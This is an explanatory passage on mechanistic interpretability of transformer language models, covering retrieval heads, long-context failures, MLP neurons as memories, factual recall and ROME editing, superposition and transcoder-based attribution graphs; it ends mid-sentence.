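In a long document, a question and its answer can be thousands of tokens apart and share few words. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that retrieve such answers. They hid a sentence, called the needle, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

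For each token the model produced in its answer, the researchers counted a head as copying if its highest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. A head that copies 7 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.7 on that test. They classed heads that score at least 0.1 as retrieval heads.

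About 3–6% of the heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, while 45–73% scored zero. Head scores in a base model and its later versions correlated above 0.8, even when the later version had extra training on long texts, so most of that version's ability to retrieve over long distances must come from heads that existed before that training.

When the researchers masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only some retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With all of them masked, it gave a fluent answer about something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23.1%, and worsened answers that required written-out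 reasoning.

The copying score doesn't show how a head finds the needle. Once the model has produced the first few words of the answer, an ordinary induction head can get a high score by matching them to the needle and copying the rest. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can also miss heads that retrieve by meaning when the model paraphrases. *DySCO* (2026) therefore selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text, and uses them to rescale attention while the model writes its answer.

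In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that copy text change from token to token. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 of them at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at least once. Masking the heads that were copying at each step harmed performance more than masking an equal number of those with the highest average scores. This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it after seeing which heads attended to the right token at that step. Still, it shows that a fixed list of 20 heads misses much of the copying.

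Retrieval also begins before the model writes its answer. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking retrieval heads only while the model answered did much less harm than also masking them while it read the prompt. The top 5% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, differed somewhat between texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. But masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens still reduced text retrieval at around 100,000 tokens to 9.1%.

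In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve models by training each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with these heads masked. On a broad benchmark at 128,000 tokens, this raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when they masked random heads instead. Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.9 points, slightly less than with random masking. They attribute the difference between the models to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen3.

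### Why long-distance connections fail

Even before this training, Llama 3.1 8B's score dropped from 56.0 points at 8,000 tokens to 46.4 at 128,000. At the longer length, it scored 95 on finding strings in artificial text but only 3 on writing answers with citations. A model can therefore do well on needle tests but poorly on other tasks that require using a long document.

One reason for failure is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the right source scores 10 points higher than each of n other tokens. Its attention weight is then

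e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + n)

which is 73% for 8,000 other tokens and 15% for 128,000. To keep the same weight when the text is 16 times as long, the score needs to be ln 16, or about 2.8 points, higher. Multiplying all scores by 1.2 would raise the weight at 128,000 tokens to 56%. Such scaling helps only if the right source already has the highest score.

Real failures involve more than dilution. When the models Wu and colleagues tested invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. The heads had found no match, so sharper attention alone wouldn't have supplied the missing fact. In other failures, the heads found only part of the needle or attended to the wrong passage.

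Models also don't use all positions in a long context equally well, a finding from earlier work on "lost in the middle" that Lin and colleagues cite. With rotary embeddings, slowly rotating pairs of entries can also reach angles in long texts that never occurred in training on shorter ones.

Some architectures also restrict many heads to a window of recent tokens. Successive layers can then carry information further in several steps by V-composition. But if the question comes at the end, the positions in between process the text before the question appears, so they would have to pass on every fact that might matter. Wu and colleagues note that the first version of Mistral 7B used such a window and failed the needle test, while the next version had full attention and passed.

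Competing matches can also cause errors. In "When Mary Jones and Mary Smith left, Mary", both surnames are marked as following "Mary". With the scores from the earlier example, each gets 47% of the weight, and the head raises both names equally. Olsson and colleagues saw a similar error in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After induction heads formed, their model became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that matches two or more tokens can avoid some of these errors, but only if the longer context differs.

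Wider heads may be better at distinguishing the right source from similar ones. For *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models that divided the same number of attention parameters among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. At 3 billion parameters, the model with eight heads of 512 numbers in its full-attention layers scored 58.5 on retrieval tasks, while the model with 32 heads of 128 numbers scored 48.3. They trained only one model of each kind at this size. At 0.6 billion parameters, the averages over three runs were 41.2 for wide heads and 31.3 for narrow ones, but scores varied widely between runs. All the models still did worse at the longest text lengths, up to 262,144 tokens.

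In the smaller models, widening only the queries and keys helped, while widening only the values didn't. This suggests that the main difficulty is selecting the right position rather than carrying the information over. Wide heads also kept their advantage when Tokui and colleagues froze all attention matrices during the additional training on long texts. They conclude that the embeddings and MLPs adapt better when heads are wide. Differences in how sharply the heads attended didn't fully explain the advantage.

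### Tracing signals between heads

To explain one prediction, a researcher needs to know which earlier outputs made a head attend where it did. In February 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), introduced a method for this called ACC++. It starts by splitting a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ for the destination and vₖ for the source, each with a strength σₖ. Up to the usual scaling, the score becomes a sum over these pairs:

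score = sum of (x_destination · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · x_source)

For the induction head in the example, one such pair might compare the current token with the mark at each source. The tracing then takes four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, such as the second "Mary" and "Jones".
2. Split the residual vector at one of these tokens into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and the embedding.
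3. Project each output onto each of the head's directions for that side. Every combination of an output and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove the strongest one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention. The method finds these signals for both the destination and the source. It starts with components that directly affect the answer's logit, then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads it finds, which builds a graph for one prompt. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompts.

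An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and ignored the softmax, so its graphs included many unnecessary parts. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the new graphs for GPT-2 small have 85 components and 154 connections on average, down from 205 and 639. For Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

The researchers also had a language model describe each signal based on texts where it was strong. Another model judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal can pass with a vague description, so these figures don't measure how many signals a person would fully understand.

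The connections explain why heads attend to particular tokens, through Q- and K-composition, but they don't trace what a head's values contain. A full account of the prediction also needs the V-composition routes. Removing candidates one at a time may also miss a smaller set that would have the same effect. Still, the traces show differences that a list of heads would not. When Franco and colleagues gave models the same task in several languages, many of the same components appeared across the graphs, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

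## What MLP layers do to a representation

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" doesn't contain "Paris". Attention heads can combine information from "Eiffel" and "Tower" at one position, but something in the model's weights has to link the pair to a city. Most researchers studying such facts have looked for that link in the MLP layers.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

Let kᵢ be row i of an MLP's first matrix, bᵢ the bias that goes with it, and vᵢ column i of the second matrix. With f for the nonlinear function and c for a constant vector, the layer computes

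MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x + b₁) v₁ + f(k₂ · x + b₂) v₂ + … + c

Each term except c belongs to one neuron. The neuron compares the normalised vector x with its input direction kᵢ, and f turns the result into an activation. The neuron then multiplies its output direction vᵢ by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. The prompt affects only the activation, so a neuron always writes along the same direction.

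Here is an invented layer with two neurons and a residual stream of four entries. The first entry is 1 if an earlier head has marked the previous token as "Eiffel", and the second is 1 if the current token is "Tower". The third raises the logit of "Paris", and the fourth raises the logit of "London". The function f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron A has the input direction (2, 2, 0, 0), a bias of −2 and the output direction (0, 0, 2, 0). Neuron B has the input direction (−2, 2, 0, 0), no bias and the output direction (0, 0, 0, 1).

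| Current token | x | Activation of A | Activation of B | Layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower" after "Eiffel" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 4, 0) |
| "Tower" after "The" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| "Bridge" after "Eiffel" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Neuron A is active only when both words are present. A single matrix couldn't do this, because its output for "Eiffel Tower" would have to be the sum of its outputs in the other two rows, and that sum favours "London". With GPT-2's GELU function, the activation of 2 would be 1.95 and neuron B's activation in the third row would be −0.05, so even an inactive neuron can subtract a little of its output direction.

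Direct logit attribution also works for single neurons. A neuron with output vector vᵢ contributes its activation times vᵢ · d ÷ s to the difference between two tokens' logits, where d is the difference between their unembedding columns and s is the final layer norm's standard deviation. In GPT-2 small, the full list for one prediction has 36,864 entries, one per neuron.

### Gated MLPs and mixtures of experts

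Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input directions:

MLP(x) = g(a₁ · x)(k₁ · x) v₁ + g(a₂ · x)(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

The function g is usually SiLU, g(u) = u ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which resembles GELU. The first factor, g(a · x), is a gate. It is 1.76 when a · x is 2 and −0.03 when a · x is −5. The second factor, k · x, can be positive or negative. If a · x is 2, the activation is 5.28 when k · x is 3 and −5.28 when k · x is −3. A gated neuron can therefore add a large positive multiple of its output direction in one text and a large negative multiple in another, so a researcher has to examine both kinds of text.

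A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score based on x. The layer keeps the highest-scoring experts, turns their scores into weights, and adds up their weighted outputs:

output = p₁ · MLP₁(x) + p₂ · MLP₂(x) + …, over the chosen experts only

If four experts had scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and the layer used two experts per token, it would run the first two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and runs two per token. Running only some of the experts lets developers add parameters without increasing the computation per token proportionally.

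Once the router has chosen the experts, the output is still a sum over neurons. But an explanation must also cover the router's choice, and a tiny change in x can replace one expert with another. The design doesn't make experts specialise in subjects a person would recognise. The neuron studies below all used plain MLPs.

### Neurons as memories

The sum over neurons resembles a memory searched by key. Each neuron's input direction is a key that matches certain texts, and its output direction is the value the layer retrieves. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer.

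"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) examined ten random neurons from each of a model's 16 MLP layers. It ran the model on every beginning of every sentence in the training data. Graduate students read the 25 beginnings that activated each neuron most and looked for patterns shared by at least three of the beginnings. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65–80% of the beginnings they read.

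In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of them depended on meaning. One neuron in layer 13 was most active after time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 after text about television programmes. A test without annotators supported this difference between layers. Removing the last token from a text changed neuron activations less in upper layers than in lower ones.

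Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output direction by the unembedding matrix and compared the top token with the one that actually came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Among the 100 neurons whose output directions most strongly favoured one token, 46 had at least one text in their 50 most activating that continued with that token. In the best example, the neuron's top token, "part", came next in 92% of its texts, such as one ending in "owing in large".

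Some neurons link a pattern to the word that follows it, but few can make a prediction alone. A typical text activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, no single neuron had the same top token as its layer. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

### Output directions promote groups of tokens

A match rate near zero in the lower layers could mean that those neurons write nothing recognisable, or that they favour a group of words rather than a single next token. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined the output directions in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2 small, without comparing them with the next token.

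For ten random neurons per layer, annotators read the 30 tokens that each neuron's output direction raised most and looked for a concept shared by at least four of them. One neuron in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another favoured units such as "kg", "yards" and "pounds". The annotators also read the top tokens for random directions and for complete MLP outputs.

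| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random directions | 22.7% | 16% |
| Complete MLP outputs, without function words | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random lists are an important control, because people can find patterns in almost any list of words. For the Wikipedia model, every concept found in random lists was a group of names. In GPT-2, only 4% of the tokens in random lists fitted a concept based on meaning, compared with 24.9% for real neurons. These concepts appeared at every depth, unlike the matches in the earlier study. They also became harder to recognise once the layer had added its neurons' outputs together, so readable lists for individual neurons don't make the layer's output readable.

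The researchers also scored each neuron for each token. The score is m(v · u), where m is the neuron's activation and u is the token's unembedding column. This is the neuron's direct contribution to the token's logit, ignoring the normalisation.

A token can reach first place because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of its rivals. To tell these apart, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer across 2,000 sentences. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a token rose to first place and stayed there, the highest score these neurons gave it averaged 8.5, and the mean score was 1.3. When a token lost first place, the figures were 4.0 and 0.1. Tokens therefore mostly lost first place because other tokens overtook them. The Wikipedia model showed the same contrast with smaller scores.

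The researchers also tested whether changing the activations would change the output. They chose ten GPT-2 neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of continuations that were toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons can thus steer GPT-2 toward the kind of text their top tokens suggest, at least at activations this high.

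### Recalling a fact

Promoting "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" takes more than one neuron at the last position. That position starts from the vector for "of", and the name of the tower is several tokens back. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed three steps. Their own example was "Beats Music is owned by", but for the Eiffel Tower the steps would be as follows:

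1. Early MLPs add many facts about the Eiffel Tower to the residual vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. Heads in later layers attend from the last position to "Tower" and extract "Paris".

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. It used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly. To find out when information reaches the last position, the experiments blocked attention from that position to other tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which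 express the relation, had its effect in earlier layers and lowered the probability by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers of both models to nearly 50%. When they set the outputs of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to zero at that token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same with attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

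This measure is rough because a word can occur in a Wikipedia passage without being a fact about its subject, and because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The much larger loss from removing MLPs is still good evidence that they do most of the enrichment.

The third step surprised the researchers, since many had expected MLPs to produce the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th at the subject before a head moved it to first place, so the heads weren't just copying the most prominent token there. In 30.2% of these extractions, at least one head's weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention layers may also store some facts.

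Attention heads can produce the right answer together even if none of them singles it out. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that attend to the subject and extract several facts about it, including irrelevant ones. Others attend to the relation and raise the logits of likely answers without favouring the right one, and a third kind attends to both. Suppose the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower's location, and a subject head adds 3 to the logits of "Paris" and "iron", while a relation head adds 2 to those of "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then gets the largest total increase, 5, although each head raised another word just as much.

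### Finding and editing a fact

The idea that MLPs at the subject's last token supply facts goes back to an experiment that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. It runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all internal vectors.
2. It runs again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so it usually fails to answer "Seattle".
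3. It runs with the same noise, but the researchers restore the saved vector at one position and layer.

The more probable "Seattle" becomes in the third run, the more the restored vector matters. This is a form of activation patching, which a later section covers. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which fits step 3 above.

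Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in the weights with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix of one MLP, W, as a memory whose key is the complete list of neuron activations. This differs from the earlier account, in which each neuron has its own key. For a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, the method takes three steps:

1. Average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. This is the key k\*.
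2. Search for an MLP output v\* that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Rome", while its predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" change as little as possible.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

The matrix C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Suppose C is the identity matrix and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The key (0, 1) then produces the output (1, 1), but we want it to produce (0, 3). The edited matrix W′ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) still produces (2, 0), because it has no overlap with the edited key. But the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes from (2, 0.8) to (1.2, 2.4), so the edit would also change the output for a subject with similar activations.

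To test for such side effects, the researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. This table gives the results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
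|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary training on the new fact, in one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edit also affected text that the model wrote freely. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. But each edit worked in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits.

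### Tracing doesn't predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits to confirm that the MLPs they had found store the facts. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in middle layers, roughly where tracing had located the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there than for facts it locates elsewhere.

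"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

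ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because they report the same result for other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also designed a task to resemble tracing, in which the edit has to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject. On that task, the tracing result was related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

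One response comes from Meng and colleagues, who had already guessed in their paper that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't mean that the fact was stored there before. An edit could also write "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh "Paris" while the weights that produce "Paris" stay intact elsewhere, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues took the mismatch as a reason to study how a model retrieves facts, and the three steps they describe don't require a fact to be stored in a single place.

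*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether ROME changes factual knowledge. It reports that edits to both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B succeed much less often when a test reverses the edited statement or uses a synonym. ROME could also change grammar, replacing "are" with "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The paper concludes that such edits affect links between particular tokens, which are sometimes brittle. This fits Meng and colleagues' own finding that edits work in only one direction.

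Tracing remains useful for finding which internal vectors carry information about the answer on a given prompt, and editing remains useful for finding which weights can change that answer. Neither method shows how the original weights produce "Paris" from "Eiffel" and "Tower".

### An attempt to read the lookup

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain this step neuron by neuron. They chose a simple kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, and gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their data covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

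The researchers could describe the steps around the lookup. Early attention heads copy the first name to the position of the last name, because neither name identifies the person by itself. "Adam Smith" shares a first name with "Adam Driver" and a last name with "Will Smith". Early MLPs then combine the names, much like neuron A in the example, and write a vector from which a linear projection can extract the sport. The researchers could reduce the lookup to five of the model's MLP layers, which gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

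But they couldn't explain what happened inside those five layers. No single neuron or layer performed the lookup, and the layers depended on each other's outputs. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses without finding one that worked. They also trained small models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, but these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the data.

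Nanda and colleagues suspect there may be little more to find. An induction head follows a rule that works for any name, but no rule leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. A model that memorises such pairs only needs weights that give the right outputs, and the intermediate values don't have to mean anything. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a large table that turns several tokens into one vector, and studying how later layers use this vector. They consider the result evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model, though they think partial explanations can be useful. They studied only one kind of fact in one model, and lookups with more internal structure may be easier to explain.

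### Facts in the geometry of the vectors

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that the subject's vector can itself contain the facts, while the MLP only selects the one the prompt asks for. For example, a landmark's vector might have one block of entries for its city and another for its country. If the city's code is (1, 0) and the country's is (0, 1), the vector is (1, 0, 0, 1). When the prompt asks for the city, the relation adds −5 to every entry in the country block, giving (1, 0, −5, −4). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0), leaving only the city's code. The same selector works for every landmark, so the MLP doesn't have to store facts about any of them.

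For N subjects with R facts each, they proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with vectors of this length:

d = 6R log N + 1

The width of the MLP also grows only with R log N. If the embeddings are random and the MLP or attention weights have to store the facts, the number of those weights must grow roughly with N times R. The geometric solution moves most of this storage into the embedding table. The total number of parameters is similar, because each of the N subjects still needs its own vector of length d.

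Ordinary training also produced such solutions. The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 facts per subject, the models needed at most 128 dimensions to learn them all, but at least 512 if the embeddings stayed random. They then froze a trained MLP, invented a new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which a table of the old facts couldn't have done.

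In 78–84% of their mistakes, models with too few dimensions gave a true fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, like answering "France" when asked for the city. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of mistakes.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict a fact's output vector from the residual vector at the subject's last token. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases in the three models tested, against 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes did best at layers roughly 50–80% of the way through the models. This shows that the answer can be read from the residual vector at the subject, but the researchers didn't test whether pretrained models use a selector like the one in their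 small models.

The two accounts are partly compatible. "Eiffel" and "Tower" are separate tokens that occur in other names, so the embedding table can't hold a vector for the whole name. Some layer has to construct it, and the experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia suggest that early MLPs do. The geometric account describes what that vector could look like and explains why later layers can extract a fact from it so easily. It doesn't explain the lookup that Nanda and colleagues couldn't interpret.

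### Where the memory picture fails

Some MLP outputs remove information already in the representation instead of adding stored information, as a memory would. In the last two layers of the 24-layer GPT-2, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found neurons that strongly lowered the logit of the leading token. Neurons that promote rare tokens account for much of this effect, and their output may leave the order of the top candidates unchanged.

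An MLP can also change the prediction by lowering the leading token's logit. Geva, Schuster and colleagues saw the last layer of their Wikipedia model replace "people" with "same". Suppose the logits before the last MLP are 5 for "people", 4.5 for "same" and 0 for "the", and the MLP adds −1, 0 and 3. "Same" now leads with 4.5, although the MLP raised "the" the most. The team found that when an MLP changed the leading token, the new one was rarely the token the MLP had raised the most, and they suggested that the layer may work as a veto. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons read information and write its negative back, which would be a more general form of erasing.

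Another problem is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The 3.6 patterns per neuron in the Wikipedia model may be a sign of this. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 most activating texts ended in "press", some about pressing a button and some about talking to journalists. Two others ended in "switched". These 25 texts show only the neuron's strongest activations. Since a typical text activates 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, the average neuron must be active on 10–50% of texts, far more than any narrow pattern would explain.

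A label based on the texts that activate a neuron most is therefore a poor guide to what the neuron does at moderate activations, and hundreds of moderately active neurons can together determine a prediction. The next section covers why neurons respond to so many things and how researchers replace them with features that are easier to label.

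## Describing the computation in features

Most neurons and attention heads have several unrelated uses, so researchers try to describe a model's computation in terms of features, which are easier to label.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for neurons with several uses is superposition, which means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose that a vector has two entries and has to represent three features, whose directions are 120° apart:

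f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Vector | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
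| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the component reads it perfectly. If two are active, it reads each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for language because most texts don't mention most things.

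If the two entries were neurons, the first would respond to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither would have a clear meaning. The overlap can be much smaller in larger spaces. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the residual stream can hold far more than 768 features with little interference.

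### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To recover such directions from a model's vectors, a sparse autoencoder turns each vector x into a list of feature activations a, and then rebuilds x from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The list a has many more entries than x, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average loss over many vectors from the model. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec need a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

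In the two-dimensional example, the autoencoder could build f₂ from a feature along (−1, 0) with an activation of 0.5 and one along (0, 1) with an activation of 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A single feature along f₂ needs an activation of only 1, for a penalty of λ, so training favours the real direction. But the same penalty can also favour merging features that are really separate. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, a single feature for the pair gives a lower penalty than two separate ones.

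An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each transcoder feature works like a neuron in a substitute MLP. It reads from one direction, writes to another, and is inactive on most tokens. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found transcoders at least as good on interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the model.

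Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If yˡ is the real MLP output at layer l, then

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = sum of W_dec(m→l) aᵐ over all layers m ≤ l

loss = sum of ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² over layers + λ · sum of tanh(k · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ) over features

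JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The vector dᵢ concatenates all the vectors that feature i writes, and k is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly measures the number of active features.

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the explanation. For an analogy about capital cities, the path from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, and 3.7 steps with an ordinary transcoder for each layer. Much of the difference arose because the ordinary transcoders had features for the same concept in successive layers, each activating the next.

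The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had a lower error, 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip.

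### Making an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Making one takes seven steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The modified model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
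4. Compute how much each active feature, token embedding and error term contributes to each later feature and to the logits.
5. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role.
7. Change some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The first two steps make step 4 possible. With the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. The influence of feature s on feature t is then a product:

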